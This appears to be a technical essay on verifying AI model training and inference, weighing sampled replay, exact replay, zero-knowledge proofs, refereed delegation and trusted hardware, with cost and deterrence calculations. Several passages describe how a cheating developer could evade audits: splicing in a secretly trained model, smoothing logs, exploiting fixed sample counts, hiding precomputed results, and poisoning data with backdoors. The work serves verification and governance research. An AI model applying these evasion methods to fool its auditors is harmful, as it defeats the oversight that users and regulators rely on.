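Suppose Alice has altered k of the N segments. Bob can choose his q segments in C(N,q) ways, and C(N−k,q) of these avoid all the altered ones. Her chance of escaping is therefore

δ = C(N−k,q)/C(N,q).

If two of the ten segments are altered, Bob has 120 ways to choose three to check. In 56 of these he sees only good segments, so he catches her with probability 64/120, or about 53%.

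For a run of 1,000 segments, he has to re-execute this many:

| Altered segments (k) | 50% detection | 90% detection | 99% detection | Certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 900 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 67 | 205 | 368 | 991 |
| 100 | 7 | 22 | 43 | 901 |

A 99% chance of detection therefore requires checking 99% of the run if Alice altered one segment, about 37% if she altered ten, and 4.3% if she altered 100.

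*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) applies the same formula to the files of compressed language models and proves that q must be at least (1 − δ)N/k. A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of weights, so a spot-check that reliably finds one altered block takes almost as much computation as recomputing the whole file.

### At most one full re-execution

When k = 1, the formula reduces to δ = 1 − q/N. The deterrence factor is then the share of the run that Bob repeats:

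ε = q/N.

Raising the chance of catching a cheater by one percentage point requires the checker to recompute another 1% of the run. Checking every segment (q = N) makes detection certain, but takes as much computation as the original run.

The work of checking copies of a garbled circuit has no such upper limit. If Bob runs one copy and opens the rest, he needs 1,000 copies to reduce δ, the chance that a cheater escapes, to 1/1,000. With segments, he gets the same δ by re-executing 99.9% of the computation. No number of copies brings δ to zero, even if Bob runs several of them.

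Bob can't use a circuit he has opened, so he always has to rely on one he hasn't checked. But a training segment has already produced its result by the time he repeats it, so he can check every segment and still use the model. Checking a segment does reveal Alice's real weights and data to him, whereas opening a circuit reveals nothing secret.

One full re-execution still takes a lot of computation. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers it unworkable for checking compliance with rules on large training runs, because the checker would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

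A poorly organized check can take even more computation. Xia, Xu and Wang's software in *REPLAYAUDIT* (2026) replayed 395 steps to check every step of a 100-step run, while replaying the run once from start to finish would have taken 100. The run had a checkpoint every five steps, and the software went back to the last checkpoint for each step it checked. This took 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 steps per segment, or 300 across the 20 segments. The software replayed another 95 steps to confirm records from the preceding segments.

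Many checkers working separately can also waste effort by repeating each other's checks. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a language model with 1.6 billion parameters whose training anyone can check, one step at a time. They hope that many volunteers will cover the whole run, which has about 85,000 steps at its main batch size. If the volunteers choose steps at random, a 99% chance that somebody checks a given step would take about 390,000 checks, or 4.6 times the number of steps in the run. Assigning each volunteer a different step would avoid the repetition.

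### How much a cheat has to change

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides training into blocks by both steps and layers (the stages through which a model passes its data). A block might cover four layers over eight steps. Alice commits to the values at the edges of each block, so Bob can check one block without loading the rest of the model. If she alters 100 of 1,000 blocks and he checks ten at random, he has about a 65% chance of catching her.

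Bob can raise that figure by asking for smaller segments, without repeating more of the computation. Suppose Alice alters a tenth of the run and Bob repeats 1% of it. With 100 segments, he checks one and catches her 10% of the time. With 1,000, he checks ten and catches her 65% of the time, as above. With 10,000, he checks 100 and catches her more than 99.99% of the time. Smaller segments require more recording, which slows Alice down. For a model with 14 billion parameters, recording added 11% to training time with the largest blocks that Jin and colleagues tested and 28% with the smallest.

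Sampling therefore works well against a cheat who wants to save money, because she has to alter many segments to save much. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks has an 87% chance of catching a provider who skips a quarter of the training steps. Sampling also works well for inference, the use of a trained model to answer queries, where each answer can serve as a segment. If a company secretly uses a cheaper model for one answer in ten, re-running 44 random answers has a 99% chance of catching it, whether it has given a thousand answers or a billion.

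Sabotage can require much less. An earlier backdoor experiment used 1,401 poisoned training examples, which would fill at least 22 blocks of four steps. Jin and colleagues estimate that checking 10% of the blocks that take in training data would catch this 90% of the time. But Alice can fit an attack into a single segment. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) points out that she could report an ordinary number of steps for one segment but take many more, using large amounts of poisoned data. She could also secretly train another model and insert it into the run, so that one segment starts with the honestly trained weights and ends with the secret model's weights. The damage carries into every later checkpoint, yet the later segments replay correctly because each starts from the state she committed to.

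If Bob checks ten of 200 steps, he catches a single altered step 5% of the time. By the condition in the previous section, the penalty must then exceed 19 times the cheater's gain. If the attack requires altering ten steps, Xia and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 1.45 times her gain is enough.

### Choosing where to look

Bob might do better by checking the most suspicious segments first. Jia and colleagues suggested checking the segments where the weights change most, because a splice would probably show up there. Later researchers found ways to forge runs that pass this check.

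In Xia and colleagues' scheme, Alice records the error and the size of the weight change at every step as she fine-tunes a model, and commits to these records. Bob's software then ranks the steps by how unusual they look. He takes about 80% of the steps he checks from the most unusual 15% and draws the rest at random from the others.

With uniform sampling, a 90% chance of checking the one bad step among 200 requires 180 checks, since ε = q/N. In a simulation where altered steps stand out, the ranking reduced this to 33. In real training, how well the ranking worked depended on the attack. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model six times, altering five of the 200 steps each time. In three runs, they quadrupled the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, at those steps, and 9 of the 15 altered steps ranked in the top 15%. In the other three, they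 skipped the weight update at those steps, and only 1 of the 15 ranked that high.

They also measured how long an audit takes, using a smaller model and 100 steps. The sample sizes below give at least a 90% chance of selecting an altered step:

| Alteration | Altered steps ranked in the top 15% | Checks, uniform sampling | Checks, targeted sampling | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled in 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
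| Learning rate quadrupled in 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Update skipped in 5 steps | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

Xia and colleagues set these sample sizes knowing which steps they had altered, so Bob couldn't choose them himself. Alice also writes the records used to rank the steps. When Xia and colleagues smoothed the records of the altered steps in the 200-step runs, targeted sampling needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for uniform sampling. Against a careful cheat, Bob should therefore make the random part of his sample large enough to be useful on its own.

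Bob can expose false records by replaying the steps he selects. In a test with the seven-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues planted two false reports and a skipped update in a 100-step run and drew ten steps to check. The audit stopped at step 35, where the record gave a weight change of zero and the replay gave 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

### When an honest replay gives different numbers

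On the graphics processors (GPUs) that train AI models, Bob's replay often differs from Alice's result even if she was honest. The checks described so far assumed an exact match. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which is rounded to −65,504 because the format can't represent it, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and different GPU models group them differently. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two lists of four numbers on two Nvidia GPUs and got 0 on one and 0.002 on the other. Over many training steps, such differences can build up into different weights.

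One solution is to allow a tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, accept a segment if the replay ends close enough to the committed checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. But an altered segment may also pass this test. If Bob detects an altered segment only with probability τ when he replays it, as with the gates in LEGO, then replaying the whole run catches a single altered segment with probability τ instead of 1.

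A tolerance that is too strict causes false alarms. If one honest segment in 1,000 fails by accident, checking ten segments flags 1% of honest runs, and checking 1,000 flags 63%. Bob would then have to investigate each failure before accusing anyone.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured both kinds of error on small neural networks with up to 500,000 parameters. A checker replays ten random segments of 50 steps each. To set the tolerance, the checker first trains a reference model and sees how closely its own segments replay. In the forged runs, the cheat really trained for only part of the time and made up the rest:

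| Share of the run made up | Forged runs that should pass, at most | Forged runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 forged runs passed. In 21 of those 22, the checker by chance drew no made-up segments. In the other, it drew the segment in which the real training had stopped, but the first 35 of that segment's 50 steps were genuine, which kept the error just within the tolerance. The tolerance also led the checker to reject about 3% of honest runs of this classifier. A cheat who altered only one segment would have a 1.5–12% chance of being caught, depending on the length of the run.

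Nguyen and colleagues report that, for networks with 300,000 parameters, checking takes 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. Almost all of that time goes into the reference model and a statistical test based on it, which looks for unusual patterns in the submitted run. Sampling itself stays well below the ceiling of one re-execution, since replaying the ten segments takes less than a second and retraining takes 6 to 25 seconds. The test couldn't distinguish made-up runs from honest ones, and the replays alone were at least as accurate as the two methods together. The checker still needs some honest training to set the tolerance, though perhaps not a full run.

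A tolerance for rounding errors leaves more room for an attack in some number formats than in others. Jin and colleagues found that in bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used for AI, rounding errors during inference were so large that an attacker could change a model's output without exceeding them. A 32-bit format made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the researchers recommend it as the minimum for checking inference. Bfloat16 was precise enough for checking training, because the attacks they tried had to change the weights by far more than the rounding errors did.

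How Bob sets the tolerance can matter more than how often he repeats the computation. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, compared the recorded output of an AI workflow with the median of five re-executions. Using the same re-executions but setting a separate threshold for each execution raised detection from 2 to 19 of 29 cases, without rejecting any honest output.

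### Making the replay exact

If both parties get exactly the same bits, Bob needs no tolerance. Using special settings and the same type of GPU for training and checking, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found no differences. In their tests on the 7-billion-parameter model and smaller ones, the settings made training steps 13% to 77% slower, with the largest slowdowns on long texts. The commitments and checkpoints added less than 1%.

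Donaghy and colleagues went further and made the results identical on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. They fixed the order of every addition, the treatment of numbers close to zero, and the way the software generates random numbers. Training took about five times as much computing as with standard software. The extra work equals about four ordinary runs, which is more than a full re-execution would take, and Alice has to do it even if nobody ever checks.

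Other methods leave more of the work to the checker. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has Alice log how she rounded intermediate results, so that a checker with a different GPU can round them the same way. The logs take up a lot of storage. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia GPUs round and add numbers when they multiply matrices, the main operation in AI models. Their software reproduces the results exactly on an ordinary processor. Alice doesn't have to change anything, and Bob only needs to know which GPU she used.

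For inference, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests converting the weights to whole numbers, which many companies already do to save computing power. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the result as long as the software handles overflow consistently.

### Storing the checkpoints

A checkpoint has to contain everything that affects the next step. Besides the weights, this includes the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, the state of the random number generator, and the position in the data. For a model the size of OPEN-1B, the weights and two averages per weight take about 19 GB at four bytes per number. Saving them every 100 steps, the interval Donaghy and colleagues used for their checkpoints, would take about 16 TB over 85,000 steps.

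Fewer checkpoints take less space but make each check longer. Xia and colleagues used a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model, so each checkpoint takes 39 MB. For a 200-step run, saving a checkpoint every ten steps takes 0.77 GiB, and Bob replays an average of 5.5 steps to check one step. Saving one every 100 steps takes 0.11 GiB, but he replays an average of 50.5. If the replay isn't exact, longer segments also accumulate more rounding error and need a looser tolerance.

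Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by drawing the sample during training. After each pass through the data, the trainer commits to the new checkpoints, learns which segments the checker has drawn, and deletes the checkpoints for the others. But if the total number of draws is fixed, the trainer can count them, and once all ten have come up, she can fabricate the rest of the run without being caught. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding on each segment independently, with the same probability each time, so that the trainer learns nothing about future draws from past ones.

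Storing inference records is much cheaper. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that it adds about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model. Privacy is more likely to be the problem here, since the records contain users' questions.

### What an opened segment reveals

To replay a segment, Bob needs the weights at its start and the data that went into it. Sharing these may not matter if Bob is a customer who supplied the data and will receive the finished model anyway, but a company that sells access to a secret model can't agree to it. A single checkpoint from late in the run may be nearly as valuable as the final model, so sampling fewer segments does little to protect the company.

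Jin and colleagues run Bob's check in Alice's data centre, inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that its owner can't look into or tamper with. Bob learns only whether the block passed. Most of these environments run on ordinary processors, which are much slower than GPUs. For the model with 14 billion parameters, checking one of the smallest blocks took about 30 seconds, while training on all 2,048 examples took 115 seconds. Several environments can check different blocks at the same time, but re-executing the whole run this way would take far more processor time than the training did. Bob also has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

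Governments checking each other's AI development would face the same problem with higher stakes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes replaying parts of declared runs in a data centre that both sides trust to keep their secrets. It suggests that in some scenarios the information could be comparable in sensitivity to the location of nuclear weapons, and that the data centre might need new hardware or very strict security. Cryptographic proofs could keep the weights hidden without trusted hardware, but they take far more computation.

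### Replaying a dishonest plan

A perfect replay shows that Alice did what she committed to. If she put poisoned examples into the dataset before committing to it, every segment will replay correctly, so even re-executing all N segments wouldn't reveal the poisoning. Xia and colleagues simulated this case, and their checks caught it 0% of the time.

A developer can also use the program itself to deceive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that she could hide finished results in the training data and write code that loads them instead of computing them. The replay would match, and she could use the chips for something else in the meantime. She could also declare the same job several times to account for computing power she spent on a secret project.

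Bob therefore has to inspect the data and the code as well as replay the steps. He could require the initial weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random, which would make it harder to plan a false run in advance. He could also check that the code has the normal structure of a training program, in which each step computes an update from a batch of data and adds it to the weights. For the data, he could ask Alice to show where a random sample of it came from, or have another AI model search it for anything suspicious. These checks are heuristics, and the formula for δ doesn't cover what they miss.

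Exact replay makes the inspection more useful. Because anyone can confirm which data went into OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues can rule out a backdoor from undisclosed data. The model may still have biases from the published data, but people who look for them there know they are searching the right dataset.

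## Choosing between sampling and proof for AI computation

A random check of segments can miss a small alteration because the error stays in the segment where Alice put it. A succinct proof spreads any error over the whole record of the computation, so a few random checks find it wherever it started. Alice sends Bob a file showing that she ran a model she had committed to on his input, and he can check it on an ordinary processor without the weights. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, Bob learns nothing about the weights from it.

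### How a proof spreads an error

Running an AI model mostly means multiplying numbers and adding up the products. Alice can prove such a sum with the sumcheck protocol, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe as one of three building blocks of proofs about neural networks. Suppose she claims that 3, 5, 4 and 8 add up to 20. She and Bob first write the four numbers as values of one formula,

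f(x, y) = 3 + x + 2y + 2xy,

which gives f(0,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 5, f(1,0) = 4 and f(1,1) = 8. They then proceed as follows:

1. Alice adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, and sends the result, g(x) = 8 + 4x. Bob checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 12 = 20.
2. Bob picks a random x, say 10. Alice now has to defend g(10) = 48. She sends h(y) = f(10, y) = 13 + 22y, and he checks that h(0) + h(1) = 13 + 35 = 48.
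3. Bob picks a random y, say 7, which gives h(7) = 167. He checks that f(10, 7) is also 167.

If Alice claims that the sum is 21, she has to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless Bob picks that x, she enters step 2 with another false claim. Real proofs use modular arithmetic and draw random numbers from a very large range. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving what a language model computed, draws from about 2^124 numbers, which would give Alice at most two chances in 2^124 of getting away with her false claim. A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

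The second building block is Alice's commitment to the data, which gives Bob the value of f in step 3. In Sable, she commits to an encoded version of the data, and Bob's software opens a random selection of its entries. This is cut-and-choose again, but changing even one number in the data now changes at least half of the entries he might open. The third building block, the lookup, handles functions that are awkward to write as sums. Alice shows that every input-output pair she used appears in a public table.

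### Why a weaker proof is hardly cheaper

Solberg calculates a δ of 2^-103. The software opens 153 positions in the encoded data and could open fewer for a δ of 2^-40, but that whole stage takes only 11 of the 92.5 seconds needed to prove a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters. Committing to the intermediate values takes about 17 seconds at any δ, nine times as long as running the model. A smaller range of random numbers would speed up some of the arithmetic, but the proof would still take many times as long as the computation.

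In the proofs with one-bit challenges described earlier, a verifier who accepts a higher δ can run fewer rounds. But with a modern succinct proof, Bob needs nearly as much computation for a deterrence factor of 0.9 as for near-soundness.

Designers aim for a chance well below 2^-40 that any one cheating attempt succeeds, because Alice usually derives the random numbers herself from a fingerprint of her own messages. This lets anyone check the proof later, but a cheating Alice can make billions of attempts in private before she sends anything.

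### What proofs cost now

Two results from November 2026 show the current overhead of proving inference. Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare developed FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its performance on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

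| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion parameters |
| Hardware for proving | One H100 GPU | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Speed | 110 tokens per second | 41–65 tokens per second |
| GPU time compared with fast 8-bit serving | 72–94 times | About 90 times |
| Main memory | About 290 GB | 101–175 GiB |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | 135–346 MiB |
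| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19–40 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Sable's factor is 41 to 50 when compared with Solberg's own software for running the model, which is slower than the 8-bit version. FlashProve also needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, once per model, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests.

The time needed for a proof has fallen quickly. The only earlier proof of the same Llama model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve proves the same number in about nine seconds.

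By default, a FlashProve proof covers one new token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens, and a reply that someone cut short still passes as a shorter reply. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the random choices among possible tokens and the point where the reply ends. But each Sable proof leaks a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Sable suits only models whose weights are public.

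Both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. With Sable, this version's most likely next token matches the original's at 86% of positions. Scores on standard tests fall less, from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad exam. The provider has to serve this version to customers because the proof doesn't cover the original.

Training takes much more computation to prove, because every step also calculates and applies changes to the weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though this kind of fine-tuning trains only a small add-on. For a model with seven billion parameters, the proof uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and it fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

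For training a frontier model from scratch, there are only estimates of how much work a proof would take. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an estimate of about 500,000 times the work of the training. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the training steps out of the proof. Alice commits to the finished model, an auditor then picks test texts, and she proves how well the model scores on them. The work of proving this doesn't depend on how long she trained. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The auditor learns how well the model does on those texts but not how Alice made it, and would miss a backdoor unless the texts happened to contain its trigger.

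### What the higher price pays for

Replaying the whole computation exactly brings δ to zero and takes one extra run, while a proof of inference takes at least 40 times as much computation as that run.

Bob can check a proof without the weights or any GPUs, which makes proofs useful when Alice's model is secret. Any number of people can also check the same proof. If 100 organizations each wanted to check the same output by replaying it, a single proof at 90 times the plain computation would take slightly less work in total. For fine-tuning, the break-even point is about 1,000 checkers. Few private conversations have 100 interested checkers, but the test results of a widely used model might.

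### A second provider and a referee

Bob can also use refereed delegation, in which he pays two providers, Alice and Carol, to run the same job. If their results match, he accepts them. If they differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree and reruns only that step.

Both providers commit to their intermediate states, so the referee can use binary search. For the 85,000 training steps of OPEN-1B, the search takes 17 comparisons, and the referee then repeats one step. The second run doubles the total work whether or not anyone cheats.

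*Verde* (2025) adapts the method to machine learning and calls it a middle ground between fully verified training and insecure heuristics. Its library, RepOps, makes the arithmetic reproducible, so the referee doesn't have to settle disputes that rounding differences would cause between honest providers.

If at least one provider is honest, δ is zero. If both agree on the same false result, Bob notices nothing. Suppose that each provider is corrupt with probability f, independently of the others, and that corrupt providers always collude. With k providers,

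δ = f^k.

If each provider has a chance f = 1/10 of being dishonest, the chance that all of them are dishonest is 1 in 100 with two providers, 1 in 1,000 with three, and one in a trillion with 12. The number of providers needed grows only logarithmically as the tolerated chance shrinks, as does the number of copies in Lindell's protocol, where one good copy is enough. This calculation assumes that the providers are independent, but *Verde* warns that they might collude or rent the same data centre. Each provider also needs the weights, which rules the method out for most secret models.

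### Trusted hardware

Many recent GPUs can run a model inside a trusted execution environment and sign a statement of which software ran. On Nvidia's H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured 4–8% lower throughput, with smaller losses for larger batches and inputs. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. The loss is also large when models are swapped in and out of memory, because everything that enters the GPU has to be encrypted and decrypted. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) measured 45–70% more throughput in this case with the protection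 switched off. Bob has to trust the chip's manufacturer, its firmware and its resistance to attack by someone with physical access. He can't calculate a δ from any of this, and a flaw could affect every chip of the same design at once.

### The prices side by side

| Method | Extra work, relative to the plain computation | Undetected-cheating probability (δ) | What Bob relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
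| Replaying q of N segments | q/N | 1 − q/N for one altered segment | Exact replay and access to weights and data |
| Replaying everything | 1 | 0 | The same |
| Two providers and a referee | 1 | 0 if one is honest, 1 if they collude | Exact replay and independent providers |
| Trusted hardware | 0.01–0.09 if well configured, up to 0.7 otherwise | Unknown | The manufacturer, the firmware and physical security |
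| Proof of inference | 41–94 | 2^-103 in Sable | Cryptographic assumptions and a whole-number version of the model |
| Proof of a fine-tuning step | About 1,000 | Near-sound | The same |
| Proof of a full training run | About 500,000 (estimate) | Near-sound | A system that doesn't exist yet |

The settings needed for exact replay slow the computation, which adds to the overhead in the first three rows. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6–8.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, while *REPLAYAUDIT* reports 13–77%. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the software and the length of the texts.

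### A provider that serves a cheaper model

Suppose an honest answer costs Alice one cent to compute and a smaller model would save her 0.7 cents. If Bob can prove that she swapped the model, she loses $10 in refunds. By the deterrence condition, he has to check at least

0.007/(0.007 + 10) = 0.07%

of answers, or one in 1,430. At that rate she would swap 1,430 answers on average before he caught her, and they would save her $10, exactly what she then loses. If getting caught cost her $1,000, he could check one answer in 143,000.

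Replaying one answer in 1,430 adds 0.07% to the computation. If the weights are secret, Bob can ask for proofs instead. Proving an answer takes 90 times the plain computation, so proving the same share of answers adds 6.3%, while proving all of them would add 9,000%.

But Bob picks which answers Alice must prove only after she has committed to them, so she has to serve the whole-number version of the model to everyone. In Solberg's tests with long prompts and batches of 32, that version produced 213 tokens per second, compared with 366 for a standard 8-bit version, so each token took 72% more GPU time. The gap may shrink, since Solberg's software is less finely tuned than the standard version. For now, the slowdown adds more to Alice's costs than the occasional proofs do.

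Models with public weights can be checked with even less computation. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider attaches a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values. The method allows for rounding differences, and it detected every change of model, prompt or number format in the paper's tests. A checker with the weights can test a random sample of these fingerprints.

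Sampling suits the case of a provider substituting a cheaper model, because the substitution is worthwhile only over many replies. The argument for proving every answer depends on a different attacker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions someone who breaks in and tampers with a model's replies. This attacker has no contract to lose and may need to alter only one reply, for instance to insert a vulnerability into a bank's software.

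Bob then has to compare the price of a proof with the damage a tampered reply would do. Solberg puts a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. If Bob thinks that an attacker tampers with one reply in 100,000, a proof is worth buying when the damage would exceed $6,400. Proofs are therefore too expensive for most conversations, but may be well worth the price for code that controls payments.

Proofs of model identity are also useful to outside evaluators, who want to know that the model they tested is the one the public gets. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought that proving which version is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful. The proof ties answers to a fingerprint of the weights, so someone still has to establish that the fingerprint belongs to the tested model.

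### A state that hides one decisive training run

Suppose two states have agreed to limit AI training, and one of them would gain a lasting military advantage from a single secret run. If that state values the advantage at 99 times what it would lose from sanctions, the other state needs a deterrence factor of 0.99.

To find a secret run, inspectors have to account for the chips, because a proof that the declared runs were honest doesn't cover a run the state would not declare. They can divide the work of all known AI chips into chip-days, pick some at random, and ask the state to show what each chip was doing that day. If the secret run takes up 1% of the chip-days, 459 random checks have a 99% chance of hitting it. For a given percentage, the number of checks needed hardly depends on how many chips there are.

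The timing of the checks matters as much as their total number. A state caught after the run has finished may keep the model, in which case only a penalty larger than the gain would deter it. By the tenth day, 46 checks a day give inspectors a 99% chance of having caught the state, which has then completed only a tenth of a 100-day run.

Advocates of near-soundness can object that the 99% figure depends on values nobody knows. A government might value the advantage at 999 times the sanctions, or believe that once it has the advantage nobody will dare to impose any. It also plays only once, so an average over many attempts does little to reassure the other side. If the cheating is a large hidden run, inspectors can meet this objection with relatively few checks. A deterrence factor of 0.999 takes 688 checks, and a δ of 10^-20 takes about 4,600, ten times as many as 99% takes. The objection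 is much harder to meet if the decisive act is small, such as planting a backdoor in one segment of a declared run, because inspectors would then have to replay 99.9% of the segments to reach 0.999.

Advocates of cheap checking can answer that gaps in the inspectors' list of chips are a bigger risk than errors in the checks. If there is a 10% chance that the state has a secret data centre, and checks on known chips miss a hidden run with probability δ = 1%, the inspectors have a 10.9% chance of missing a run. Lowering δ to practically nothing would reduce this to 10%. Spending the money on finding secret data centres or protecting whistleblowers would probably help more than lowering δ.

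That answer depends on the state letting inspectors see what a chip was doing. Replaying the chip's work could expose military secrets. Trusted hardware would mean relying on chips from a handful of companies, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider that reliance a liability between states. A zero-knowledge proof may be the only check that both sides accept, even if neither needs a δ of 2^-100.

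### Proving only a random sample

The two approaches can be combined by sampling which segments to check and proving only those. If a proof takes R times the work of the step it covers, proving q of N steps adds

R × q/N

to the work of the run. The next table uses R = 1,000, the figure for fine-tuning, and a run of 100,000 steps. The chance of catching the cheat is 99% in every row.

| Altered steps | Steps to prove | Extra work, relative to the run |
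|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 44 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 458 | 4.6 |
| 100 | About 4,500 | 45 |
| 1 | 99,000 | 990 |

The hybrid keeps Alice's weights secret, but like replaying a sample, it can miss cheating in the steps Bob doesn't check. In the last row, Bob might as well ask for a proof of the whole run. Even the proofs in the second row take too much computation for a frontier model, so a usable hybrid also has to sample within each step.

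Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed such a system for training from scratch:

1. The trainer publishes fingerprints of the training plan, the data and the initial weights.
2. During training, the trainer's GPUs fingerprint six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step and add them to a public chain.
3. A device that belongs to the auditor records fingerprints of the messages between the machines. Without it, the trainer could commit to a run that never took place.
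4. Once the chain is fixed, the auditor picks a step and some random entries in its results.
5. The trainer repeats the step on ordinary GPUs and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen entries follow from the committed inputs.

The proof follows the GPU's actual rounding, so the trainer doesn't have to switch to a whole-number version of the model. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the trainer's work would grow by 2–10%, mostly to make the arithmetic reproducible. The trainer would also keep 81 TB of weights from the latest 100 steps.

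They haven't built the system. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems, of which the riskiest is proving backpropagation (the calculation of how to change the weights) for a model with a million parameters or more. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick. Other work on splitting proofs into parts is at a similar stage. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's computation one layer at a time, but its times even for a model as small as GPT-2 are projected from smaller tests.

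The auditor would check 4,605 entries per result, which detects an alteration of at least 1% of the result's entries with probability 1 − 10^-20. If the trainer alters a single entry in a table with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, a sample of the same size finds it 0.002% of the time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues derive the 4,605 from that detection target, not from what a cheater could gain or lose. *REPLAYAUDIT* calculates the penalty that a given sample requires, and *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* sets its audit rate from the workers' collateral, so both come closer to covert security. If the training proof were designed this way, it would need 688 entries, about a seventh as many, to deter a cheater whose gain is 999 times the penalty. The trainer would save little, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect all the proofs together to cost a fraction of a percent of the training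 budget.
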